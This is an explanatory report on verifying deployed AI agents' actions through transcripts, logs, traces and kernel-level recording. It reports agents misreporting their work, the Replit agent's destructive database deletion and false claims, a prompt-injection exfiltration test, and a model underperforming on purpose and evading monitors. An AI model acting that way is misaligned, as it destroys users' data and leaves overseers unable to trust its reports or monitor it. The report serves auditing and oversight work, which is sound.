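# How to verify what a deployed AI agent did, when, where and for whom

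## What must be established before anyone can say what an agent did?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, which let the text it produces cause actions in other computer systems. People use agents to edit program code, search websites, send emails and place orders. One agent may work for hours, in many copies at once, on machines that belong to several companies. Its principals are the people and organisations it acts for or who answer for it: the developer who built it, the operator who runs it and the user who set the task. Eventually one of them will want to know what the agent did. An auditor, who checks the agent's conduct for a principal, a regulator or the public, may also want to know. Finding out can take time even for a company with good access. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed a break-in on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI linked its own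 agents to the break-in only on 20 July, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

### How a deployed agent works

The model at the centre of an agent only produces text. It keeps no memory between calls, which is why Willison, in *How coding agents work*, calls models stateless. The model becomes an agent through the harness, the software that builds its input, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results.

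Willison gives the example of a question about the weather in San Francisco. The harness sends the model the question and a note explaining that a weather tool exists and how to request it. The model replies with a tool call, a line of text that names the tool and the city. The harness finds that line, runs the weather function, adds the result below the earlier text and sends everything back to the model, which can now answer. The text and data that the model receives at a given step are its context.

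Larger agents repeat this cycle many times. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that a single user request to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the model stops asking for tools and writes a closing message. Bolin adds that the main output is often the files the agent changed along the way, not the closing message.

A tool call is a request from the model, and the harness determines the conditions under which that request has any outside effect. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) treats this division as the reason to hold the harness itself to account. If the model calls a payment tool, the harness may block the call, attempt the payment once and fail, or attempt it twice and pay both times.

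The context can also differ from what the user remembers writing. When the context grows too long, the harness replaces older parts with a summary, which engineers call compaction. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which compaction programs kept on average only 17% of the constraints that users had set. The transcript, the stored sequence of a run's inputs, outputs, tool calls and results, may still contain the full instruction. So an auditor can find a spending limit in the transcript that was no longer in the context when the model placed the order.

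### Who controls which part

In a hypothetical case, a company allows a purchasing agent hosted in Ireland to spend up to 500 US dollars on a software licence. The agent starts another agent, called a sub-agent, in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) in the United States and delegates the job to it. The sub-agent orders the licence from a supplier in Singapore, which charges 740 dollars.

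At least five kinds of party had a hand in that charge.

| Party | What it controls | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model version, the computers that run it, part of the prompt | The AI company whose model the agents query |
| Harness operator | Instructions, available tools, permissions, compaction, the transcript | The company itself, or a vendor that runs the agent for it |
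| Cloud host | The machines, their clocks and their network connections | Data centres in Ireland and the United States |
| Tool provider | The program that receives a tool call and acts on it | The maker of the ordering tool |
| Outside service | What happens once the request arrives | The supplier in Singapore |

One firm may fill several of these roles, but we can't assume that it does. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) names popular harnesses from model providers, such as Claude Code and Codex, and one from a code-editor maker, Cursor. Control is divided even within a single prompt. In Bolin's account, OpenAI's server writes the system message and fixes the order of the first items, while the harness on the customer's side supplies the instructions and the list of tools. The server returns the model's reasoning to the harness as a summary plus an encrypted block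 that the server can decrypt.

Tools are a weak point in this arrangement. The Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. A tool can also change after someone has vetted it and still be trusted, an attack that *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* calls a "rug-pull". In the purchasing case, checking the ordering tool in spring would prove little about an order placed in autumn.

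What each party can see depends on its place in the chain. Chan's *Visibility into AI Agents* points out that a company that runs agents for users tends to have all their inputs and outputs, whereas a tool provider sees the requests that reach its tool. If users run agents on their own hardware, no company has that wider view, and the users have to keep the logs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides the work by role: developers build the logging, deployers configure and protect it, and whoever operates the orchestration layer (the software that passes tasks between agents) keeps the trail coherent across organisations. If an Irish agent uses an American sub-agent run by a different vendor, it is not obvious who would be the operator of that layer.

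*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft proposal to the internet standards body IETF, gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Without records that link the request to the booking, the user cannot tell which of the three agents was at fault, and so doesn't know whom to ask for a refund.

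### Six claims inside one sentence

"The agent overspent" sounds like one claim. It contains six, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for the next. In the invented case the company must find out:

1. Which run acted. A run is one execution of an agent on one task. Did the sub-agent that the purchasing agent had started place the order, or did another copy, or an employee who used the same account?
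2. On whose authority it acted. Did the 500-dollar limit reach the sub-agent at all? Did anyone with the right to do so raise it?
3. What request went out. Which product, how many, at what price, and were there earlier attempts that the supplier or the harness refused?
4. When. Did the order precede or follow an approval, a price change or the end of the agent's permission?
5. From which machine. Did the order leave the American sandbox, the Irish server or some other computer that held the same password?
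6. What changed in the world. Did the supplier issue one licence or two, did 740 dollars leave the company's account, and can the company still cancel?

Administrators of ordinary computer systems already use a similar list. A control from the US standards institute NIST, reproduced in Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, requires audit records to establish the type of event, its time, place, source and outcome, and the identity of those associated with it. The control does not list authority, which needs its own entry for agents because permissions can change during a run, through a new approval or a delegation, so Kühlewind and Birkholz want auditors to treat authorisation as a state that evolves over time. Present practice falls short of this. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study that replayed existing agent logs through a program that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely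 included approvals and never included timestamps, so the program could do little more than flag risky kinds of action.

A logged approval can also be weaker evidence than it appears. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, constructs a teaching case about a firm whose rules require a person to approve each external email with an attachment. For one email, the agent's log contains a click on "confirm" under an employee's account, but the firm's authorisation server, which issues the actual permissions, has no grant that covers the email. The click is evidence that somebody or something pressed a button in the agent's own interface, which does not satisfy the firm's rule.

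A log must include the details of each request an agent makes. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the action. The paper also proves that if a rule depends on a certain field, and no relevant entry in the log contains that field, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many other events it holds. For example, nobody can settle a dispute about a price from a log of ten thousand purchasing steps that omits prices.

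Nian and colleagues write the result of an audit as five terms, (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*): the action, its context, the verdict ("comply" or "violate"), the party responsible, and how the record is protected against changes. The notation helps separate facts from judgements. The six claims supply the action, the context and much of what is needed to assign responsibility. Whether the agent complied is a further judgement that requires a stated policy. The last term, *σ*, describes the evidence rather than the agent.

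An agent's effects on the world are easier for a test laboratory to verify than for the company. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) presents a test system that records the state of the environment before and after each run, through channels the agent cannot manipulate, so it does not rely on the agent's report. This works because the tester controls the services in the test, which are imitations. The company cannot take a snapshot of a supplier's order system in Singapore, so for the sixth claim it depends on the supplier, its bank, and whatever licence file actually arrived.

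### Integrity, completeness and attribution

Even if the company obtains a log with an entry for every claim, it still has to ask how far to trust the log. The answer depends on three properties that people often confuse, though none of them guarantees the others. Integrity means that nobody has changed the record since its author wrote it. Completeness means that no relevant action is missing from it. Attribution means that one can link an action to a particular agent run and to the principal behind it.

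Integrity without completeness is easy to produce, and Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, produced it on purpose. They gave the harness of a programming agent, aider, a hash chain over its own log. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data and that changes if the data change; in a hash chain each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so that later edits show. Then they made the harness write falsely as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it inserted a sentence that the model had never produced. The hash chain verified on all 28. It had done its job, since nobody had touched the logs after the harness wrote them. (The inserted sentences also show that an intact log can be plainly untrue.)

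In Zhao's email case, the records also leave it unclear who sent one of the emails. The agent's signed log passes every check and lists three external emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, shows four from the same account. The signature doesn't show whether the agent sent the fourth by a route it does not log, the log dropped an entry, or a person used the account.

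A complete record can still be altered, and it may not identify the run behind each action. In the example of the invented supplier, the table lists every order from the company's account. An employee later changes "500" to "740" in one row, and the table has no protection against such changes. The row also does not identify the run that placed the order, because several of the company's agents share the account.

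It is also possible to know which run produced a record without having a complete record. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, unmodified. They knew which run had produced each file because they had started the runs themselves. Yet in 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, the files lacked tool calls that the model had made. For example, when the model sent several calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In all sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined, only the harness wrote the record, so an outsider could not have checked the files without trusting the harness. Of 365 unaltered records that they compared with an outside log, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. A reader with only the file could not tell whether it was one of the misleading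 ones.

Attribution often fails partway along a chain of delegation. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which agent A delegates to agent B, and the log records B's call to an outside service but not A's instruction. The supplier in Singapore might likewise identify the American sub-agent with certainty but have no record of the Irish agent, the company or the limit.

### Where the verifier stands

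Someone who watches a run live can still stop it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that monitoring at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, detected unusual data leaving a test system, and that the team contained the incident within an hour. Chan notes that live monitoring works best when a person or program can judge an action quickly, for instance by a rule that refers payments above a certain amount to the user. A 740-dollar order would trigger such a rule, provided the monitor could see the price. A monitor also sees only what passes through the point where it is installed, so one on the Irish server may see the delegation leave but never see the order.

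Reading the records afterwards gives an auditor more time to judge and lets them combine what several parties kept. Some harm only becomes recognisable late. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, and that the agency concerned received notice on 10 September. By then it was too late to capture anything that had not been recorded in June. As Zhao observes, only a record of the run shows what an agent did, so a copy of its settings, which shows what it could do, is a poor substitute.

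Many verifiers will never see the raw records, because the supplier has little reason to open its order system to a customer and agent transcripts are full of personal and confidential material. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want to let a party register only the hash of a conversation with an independent log, which returns a receipt. If the supplier later produces the order form, the company can check its hash against the registered one. A match means that the form existed, with the same wording, at the time of registration. Without the form, the hash doesn't reveal whether the order was for 500 dollars or 740.

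A verifier has to know exactly what claim is being checked. Zhao calls a claim auditable when it names the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and a rule for the decision, before anyone looks at the evidence. "Our agent respects its budget" is not auditable because it gives no policy version, period or records. "Every order that the purchasing agent or its sub-agents placed in March fell within a grant that a named person had approved beforehand" comes closer because it specifies the actions and the period, though it still needs to name the records. Once a claim is auditable, the evidence supports it, contradicts it or leaves it undecidable.

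The claim about March is much easier to contradict than to support. One authenticated order outside every grant refutes it, so long as the record of grants is complete. To explain why support is harder, Zhao compares two possible histories of the same month. In one, an agent takes two actions, both with valid grants. In the other, it also takes a third action without a grant and leaves it out of its log. The agent's log is identical in both histories, so no rule based only on that log can return "supported" and be right in both cases. To support the claim, the company would need a record that someone else keeps and that every order must pass through. If no such record exists, the auditor should answer "undecidable" and name the missing record.

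## Can the agent's own account of its actions be relied on?

The quickest way for a company to find out what its purchasing agent did is to ask the agent, and the answer will often be right. But the model writes that answer after the fact, from whatever text it still has, and nothing ensures that it matches what happened. The company can use the answer to decide where to look, but not to establish whether the order cost 500 dollars or 740.

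### How an agent comes to describe its past

When a user asks what the agent bought and for how much, the model writes its reply from the context and doesn't look anything up unless it makes a new tool call. If the order confirmation is still in the context, the model can copy the price from it. If the confirmation is no longer there, the model can still write a price, which may be wrong.

Text can drop out of the context in several ways. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A harness may discard this reasoning once the model has answered, so the model cannot reread it if someone later asks why the agent chose a supplier. Compaction may drop a failed order or the reason for it. Delegation has a similar effect. In the purchasing case, the agent in Ireland never saw the tool calls of its sub-agent in the United States, so its account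 of the order relies solely on the summary that the sub-agent sent back.

Some agents also keep notes. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week exercise in which twenty researchers tried to break agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source harness. OpenClaw gives each agent a long-term memory file and daily logs, and prompts it to save important information before compaction. The agent decides what goes into these notes and can edit them later, so an auditor who checks the agent's report against them is comparing two accounts written by the same agent.

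### Four causes of a false report

A false report can come from missing information, invention, training that rewarded claims of success, or deception. The user may read the same sentence in all four cases. The cause still matters, because a longer context might supply missing information but would not prevent deception.

One of the OpenClaw agents, Ash, made a false report, apparently mostly because it lacked information. A researcher who was not its owner asked it to delete an email that contained a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its own local email setup, then claimed that the secret was gone. Its owner found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. Ash had reported on the machine it could reach without checking the server. When the owner asked for a summary of the day, Ash published a post that included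 the line "Nuclear options work". Shapira and colleagues were looking for single counterexamples, so the case shows that such reports occur but not how often.

In April 2025 the research laboratory Transluce investigated a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model whose answers described actions it could not have taken. In some conversations, the answers included claims that it had a laptop. Missing information can't explain such a claim, because the laptop never existed. A plausible explanation is that the model made it up by continuing the conversation as a person in its place might have, since a person who had really done the work could well have mentioned a laptop. It's hard to be sure, though, because training may also have favoured the claim for making an answer sound better supported.

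The best-known case from that year shows how little a user can learn from an agent's statements alone. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who was using the agent to build an application. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway. In a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he recalled that the agent had called a rollback impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin thought that the agent had either made this up or not known about the recovery options, and it is unclear from the published accounts which was true.

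The same agent also confessed to the deletion, which Replit's chief executive publicly confirmed. But the confession was weak evidence. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin had asked the agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The question already mentioned the deletion, the lack of permission and the freeze, so the agent could agree without consulting any record of what it had done. An auditor would do better to ask which commands the agent ran and then look for them in the transcript.

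Training is the hardest cause to demonstrate. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the grader reads the closing message without checking the result, a false claim of success scores as high as real success. This is a good reason to expect false claims, but a user can't confirm from one transcript that training caused one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has proposed a more direct test, which only the developer can run or permit. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent* explains that investigators would remove parts of the training data and see whether the misbehaviour changes.

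Deception means that the agent acts to hide what it did. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue compiled for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, contains 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its task and showed some element of deception. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. The transcript was therefore a better source in these incidents than what the agent told the user.

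The 44 incidents are not a random sample, so 25 out of 44 is not a rate of lying. METR chose 18 of them because they looked interesting, from more than a hundred solutions in its own capability tests that it judged to be cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, which describe the developer's tests of new models. Three came from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR adds that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

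### Reports checked against independent records

Better evidence on frequency comes from experiments where researchers know what happened without asking the agent. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) used a public test in which an agent serves a simulated customer, such as one with a telephone fault. They told the agent to end every message with a tag for the stage of the task: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. To find the correct tag, they replayed the conversation in a fresh copy of the test system and read the system's state before looking at the agent's tag.

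Before they had changed anything, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 named the right stage at 90.6 to 99.4% of the points checked. They were right at 87.3 to 88.9% after the task was complete, but at only 5.8 to 11.5% in the middle of it. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model in the test, was right at every point mid-task but at only 48.1% after completion, when its wrong tags all named an earlier stage. The researchers calculated Astra's figures after removing some formatting that their program rejected.

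Agents don't always exaggerate their progress when they make these errors. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82 to 90% of the wrong tags named a stage that the agent had already left, and only 10 to 18% claimed completion too early. If training had merely taught these models to claim success, we would expect more premature claims of completion.

In a separate test with scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues removed a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models, although the task was just as unfinished as before. The researchers made both changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Some models may have used "completed" to mean that they had nothing left to do themselves. That would still mislead a user who wants the whole job done. An agent that hands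 a purchase to a sub-agent is in a similar position to the models in this test.

The scripted tests also suggest that missing information is only part of the problem. When Wang and colleagues put the correct stage into the context, the models still did much worse mid-task than at the end. In most of these failures, the model omitted the report or made a tool call when a report was due, rather than reporting the wrong stage.

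Omission also dominates in a security experiment. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, gave 15 models a routine data task in a folder with a planted file that had the same name as a standard component of the programming language Python. When a program requested that component, Python could instead load the planted file, which wrote a marker to disk and then passed control to the genuine component, so the task continued as normal. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every change to the files.

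The planted code ran in 62 of 90 trials. In 49 of those 62, the agent's final report did not mention the security problem. Three of the 13 reports that did mention it stated that the code had not run, and in one of those three trials the monitor had recorded 19 executions.

The 49 silent reports are less damning than the three denials. The prompt was one sentence about processing data, so an agent could have considered the planted file irrelevant to the user. But in 46 of the 62 trials, the agent wrote something during the run that showed awareness of a risk, so in at least 33 trials it noted a problem and left it out of its report. The exact percentages may not apply to other agents, because there were only six trials per model and a single harness.

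### Chain of thought as a second self-report

The main reason to read the chain of thought is that what those agents wrote along the way differed from what they told the user. It may contain a doubt, a plan or a reason that the agent leaves out of its closing message. It can also help to distinguish deception from invention. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* refers to experiments in which models stated an intention to lie in their chain of thought and then lied. AI Digest says that such statements are rare and that self-serving falsehoods without a stated intention are more common.

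Still, a model writes its own chain of thought and can leave things out of it. Gizmodo reports that a 2025 paper with several OpenAI co-authors already described the chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" means of monitoring agents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that it has since become less useful for monitoring. Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast reports control scores of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra.

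Astra may write less incriminating text because it misbehaves less, and OpenAI reports that it breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. But when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors in tests, the model underperformed on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. So a clean chain of thought does not rule out misconduct, at least when someone has instructed the model to hide it. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra conceals messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, but it still concludes that auditors need techniques beyond the chain of thought.

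OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a related limitation. It measures how often the model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, but it can count only reasoning that the model writes down. A lower count in the next model could mean that the model reasons less about grading or monitoring, or only that it writes less of this reasoning down.

A passage in which the agent plans to exceed its budget is therefore a strong reason to investigate, but the absence of one should lower an auditor's suspicion only a little, and less for Astra than for Sol. The company in the purchasing case may be unable to read the full reasoning at all if its provider encrypts it, as OpenAI does with Codex.

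### Using the report as a lead

It is still worth asking an agent what it did. Asking takes little effort, and in Wang and colleagues' customer-service test, the models that gave stage reports at all were often right, at least at some stages. A follow-up question can also improve an answer. When a researcher asked one of the OpenClaw agents for all emails from a twelve-hour period, it listed six. When he asked it to cross-check, it returned all 18, presumably because it went back to the mailbox.

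Developers may also be able to make the reports more honest. Researchers at Anthropic got their best results by training models further on general examples that discourage deception and by using prompts that encourage honesty. Even their ideal, a model that is truthful to the best of its knowledge, would report a wrong price if its sub-agent had given it one, so somebody still has to compare the report with the state of the systems the agent acted on.

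Suppose the agent in Ireland reports at the end of the job that it bought one licence for 480 dollars, within the limit, that a first attempt failed and cost nothing, and that the order can no longer be cancelled. The company can check each of these statements separately.

| What the agent wrote | Where the company checks | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| It bought one licence | The supplier's order history | Correct |
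| The price was 480 dollars | The company's bank statement | False: the charge was 740 dollars |
| A first attempt failed and cost nothing | The supplier's order history and the bank statement | Correct: one refused order, no charge |
| The order cannot be cancelled | The supplier's terms, then a request to cancel | False: the supplier accepts cancellations for 14 days |

To find the cause of the wrong price, the company compares the message with the context the model had when writing it. The sub-agent's summary gives 480 dollars. The sub-agent's transcript shows that it also accepted a 260-dollar support contract at checkout, which the summary omits. So the agent in Ireland passed on the only figure it had. If the summary had given 740 dollars and the agent had still written 480, missing information would probably not explain the error. The company would then have to look for signs of the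 other causes, and might not get a clear result.

The claim about cancellation is worth checking right away because, as in the Replit case, the user loses something by believing it, and testing it takes little effort.

The company should also ask the supplier for the full order history, not only the open orders. In ten of the 62 trials in which the planted code ran, the agent later deleted or overwrote the marker, so the folder's final state no longer showed what had happened. Similarly, an order that an agent placed and then cancelled would be missing from a list of open orders.

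To find purchases that the agent left out of its message, the company has to take each charge on the bank statement and check whether the agent reported it. Checking every sentence in the message, however carefully, will not reveal them.

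## What records does an agent leave, and who keeps them?

To check its agent's report, the company in the purchasing case needed a bank statement, the supplier's order history and the transcripts of two agents. Different parties wrote these records, and each saw only part of what happened. It helps to know in advance which records an order leaves, because some exist only if somebody turned on recording before the agent started.

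### Where an action leaves a record

| Place | What it sees | What it misses | Who could alter the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's workspace | Files and notes that the agent left | Whatever the agent deleted or never wrote down | The agent, and anyone with access to the machine |
| Harness | Tool calls, results, and approvals if its programmers log them | What a tool does once it has started | The harness operator, and the agent if it can write to the log |
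| Model provider | The full context and every reply | Whether the harness carried out a tool call | The provider |
| Gateway between agent and tools | Requests and replies that pass through it | Requests that take another route | Whoever runs the gateway |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, network connections | The purpose of these events, and anything on other machines | The machine's administrator, or an agent with the same rights |
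| Service acted upon | The requests it received and what it did about them | The user's instructions, and often which run sent the request | The service |

The workspace is easy to collect, but the agent creates and deletes files there as part of its job, so a missing file is weak evidence. The deleted markers in Yang and colleagues' security experiment are an example.

The harness usually has the fullest record because it carries out the tool calls, but its programmers decide how much it writes down. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes logging in current agent frameworks as inconsistent and proposes a module that makes one entry before each action and another when the action ends or fails. If the program crashes during a payment, the first entry still shows the auditor that an attempt began.

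The model provider receives the context at every step, so its copy could reveal that the harness had left something out. But the provider may not keep that copy for long. Chan notes that some providers promise business customers not to log inputs or outputs, and that Google still kept logs for 72 hours under its version of this promise. A company that noticed the wrong charge on its monthly bank statement would probably be too late to get the copy.

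A gateway is a server that relays requests between agents and tools. The company can run one itself and use it with any harness. The gateway's record is complete only if requests have no other route, as with the mail gateway in Zhao's email case. If the sub-agent in the purchasing case can open its own connection to the supplier from a command line, a gateway in Ireland may have no entry for the order.

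### The 2024 visibility scheme

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) provides the usual scheme for organising such records. It defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and proposes three ways to get it: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

An agent identifier is a label on what an agent sends out, including its requests to tools. It may identify one particular agent or only show that some agent was involved. It can also lead to an "agent card", which describes the underlying system, this particular agent's permissions and the people responsible for it. If the order for the licence had carried such a label, the supplier could have known it was dealing with an agent. If the card had included the 500-dollar limit, the supplier could have refused the order.

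Real-time monitoring means checking actions as they happen. It doesn't require anyone to store them, so it appeals to customers who worry about confidentiality. But a provider may block a suspicious action and keep no record for an auditor to examine.

Activity logs are records of an agent's inputs and outputs. Chan expects the agent operator's logs to show how a tool affected the agent's behaviour, and the tool provider's logs to show more about the tool's own effects. Logs should be more detailed when the risk is higher. Chan first wants a better understanding of these measures and of how to limit their negative effects, such as the loss of privacy when information about an agent reveals a lot about its user. Chan does not call for anyone to introduce the measures immediately.

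All of this is simplest when one company runs the agent for its users. Agents can also run in a decentralised way, for instance when a user downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, or combines systems from several companies so that none of them sees the whole agent. Someone who wants to avoid detection could choose such a set-up on purpose. Chan suggests two kinds of party that could still insist on visibility:

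- Companies that rent out computers could look for large deployments of agents and ask for proof that the user has visibility measures in place.
- Tool and service providers could refuse requests from agents without an identifier. A bank, for example, might accept payments only from agents with identifiers from deployers it trusts.

The first suggestion would do nothing about a single 740-dollar order, which takes very little computing power. The second could work, but an agent can avoid it by using the supplier's website as a human customer would, and perhaps by presenting forged or stolen identification. Also, if useful services accept only agents from certified companies, those companies can log as much as they like, because honest users have nowhere else to go. The paper's possible remedies include voluntary standards, free certification by an independent body, and identifiers only for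 high-risk tools.

Activity logging has advanced a lot since then. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for records of what software does, has set shared names for the steps of an agent's run. According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, the coding agents VS Code Copilot, Codex and Claude Code can all export such records, although Claude Code's support for full traces is still in beta. Identifiers have advanced less. OpenTelemetry has a field for an agent's identifier, but that field is part of the operator's own records, whereas the label Chan proposed travels with the request to the supplier.

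### One order as an OpenTelemetry trace

A trace is a set of linked records that shows which step caused which across several programs. Each record, called a span, has a start time, an end time, an identifier and usually the identifier of the span above it. For an agent, the top span is normally `invoke_agent`, which covers the run. Each call to the model has a `chat` span below it, and each tool call has an `execute_tool` span.

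The conventions are unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not officially released them there as of 21 August. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* still defines the fields but marks each as moved. The requirement levels below come from the April version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, so they may change before a release.

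Suppose that the sub-agent in the purchasing case calls a tool named `place_order`. The span for the successful order would contain these fields:

| Field | Value in the invented case | Requirement level |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `execute_tool` | Required |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | `place_order` | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.tool.description` | "Orders software from a supplier" | Recommended if available |
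| `gen_ai.tool.type` | `function` | Recommended if available |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | `call_4417` | Recommended if available |
| `error.type` | Absent, because the order succeeded | Required after an error |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | One licence, one support contract | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Order number, total of 740 dollars | Opt-in |

The operation name distinguishes a tool call from a call to the model. The tool's name and description come from the harness, so they would stay the same if the tool's maker changed the program behind them. The type `function` means that the model supplied the parameters and a client-side program carried out the call.

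The sub-agent's first attempt, which the supplier refused, should have its own span, with an `error.type` if the ordering tool reports the refusal as an error. If the tool instead returns "order refused" as an ordinary reply, the harness may record a successful tool call, and only the result field would show that nothing was bought.

The call identifier connects the span to the model's reply, which contains the same identifier next to the request. But recording the model's replies is also opt-in. By default, the auditor has the identifier only in the tool's span and must infer from the order of events which reply led to which call.

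The most serious gap is that recording the arguments and the result is opt-in. By default, the company would learn that `place_order` ran without an error and how long it took, but not what the sub-agent ordered or what it cost. No number of other entries can make up for a missing field, as Nian and colleagues proved. OpenTelemetry leaves this content out because it is often sensitive and large. For live systems with sensitive data or large volumes of it, the project recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting a reference to it in the span. It has not yet settled on a common format for that reference.

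Even with content recording switched on, the company may not get the original text. OpenTelemetry lets the operator add code that changes messages before the harness records them, and it also lets instrumentation shorten them. The operator may have good reasons to change messages, such as removing customers' names. The auditor should still ask whether such code was running, because the span may not show it.

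The spans higher up add context. A `chat` span records the model that the harness requested and, if available, the model that answered, along with the amount of text processed and the reason the model stopped. It also names the provider, but the name may be wrong because one company may pass requests on to another's model without the software that writes the span detecting it. Its `server.address` is the address of the model's server, so it doesn't show where the order went. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the agent's identifier and version and a conversation identifier to the `invoke_agent` span, when available.

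None of the generative AI fields is for an approval, a permission or a spending limit. A company would be wise to add its own field for the 500-dollar limit, but other companies' software won't be able to interpret it.

Names also differ between versions. Greptime (2026) lists changes in every release from v1.37 to v1.41, including one that replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing software not to switch to the new names by default, so two harnesses in the same company may use different ones. An auditor who searches for only one name could miss the records that use the other.

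A trace can continue beyond the company's own machines. Many harnesses reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and outside tools. OpenTelemetry's conventions for MCP let the harness pass the trace's identifier to the tool's server, which can then add its own spans to the same trace. Wang points out that not every MCP program does this. In the purchasing case, the maker of the ordering tool would have to support it, and the supplier would too for the trace to reach Singapore.

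### Recording in the operating system

A harness can write spans only for the steps it detects. If the sub-agent runs a script from the command line, the harness may record a single command, even if the script contacts the supplier three times. The operating system is harder to bypass, because a program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to start another program, open a file or connect to a network.

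Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) built AgentSight, a recorder that uses this fact. It relies on eBPF, which lets an administrator run small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel without changing the agent. AgentSight collects kernel events, such as a program starting or a connection opening, and the text that the agent exchanges with its model. This text is encrypted on the network, so AgentSight reads it before the encryption library on the agent's machine encrypts it or after the library decrypts it.

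AgentSight then tries to connect the two streams, using three kinds of clue:

1. It follows which program started which, so that it can trace a command back to the agent through any programs in between.
2. It looks for events within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a reply from the model.
3. It looks for file names, web addresses or commands from the reply in the events that follow.

The recorder, AgentSight, slows the agent only slightly. Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code on three programming tasks, three times each with AgentSight and three times without. With AgentSight, understanding a code repository took 3.4% longer, writing code 4.9% and compiling a repository 0.4%. The average of 2.9% fits the paper's claim of less than 3% overhead, but two of the three tasks exceeded 3%. With so few runs, small differences between tasks may be due to chance.

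In one test of AgentSight, the researchers asked an agent to download and build a program. The program's instructions led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt. Following that prompt, the agent read a system file that lists user accounts and sent the file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the attack from the visit to the web page to the outgoing data, and reduced 521 events to 37. A second language model analyzed the result and classified it as an attack with high confidence.

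This demonstration is useful, but it doesn't establish how often AgentSight connects the right events. Zheng and colleagues write that their three clues "definitively" establish cause and effect, but they also describe the program's linking as heuristic. They present three case studies and don't report a rate of wrong or missed links. AgentSight could miss a link if a script waited an hour before placing an order, far outside the time window, or assembled the supplier's address from pieces, so that the address never appeared in the model's reply. If several sub-agents run inside one program, the order in which programs started can't distinguish them.

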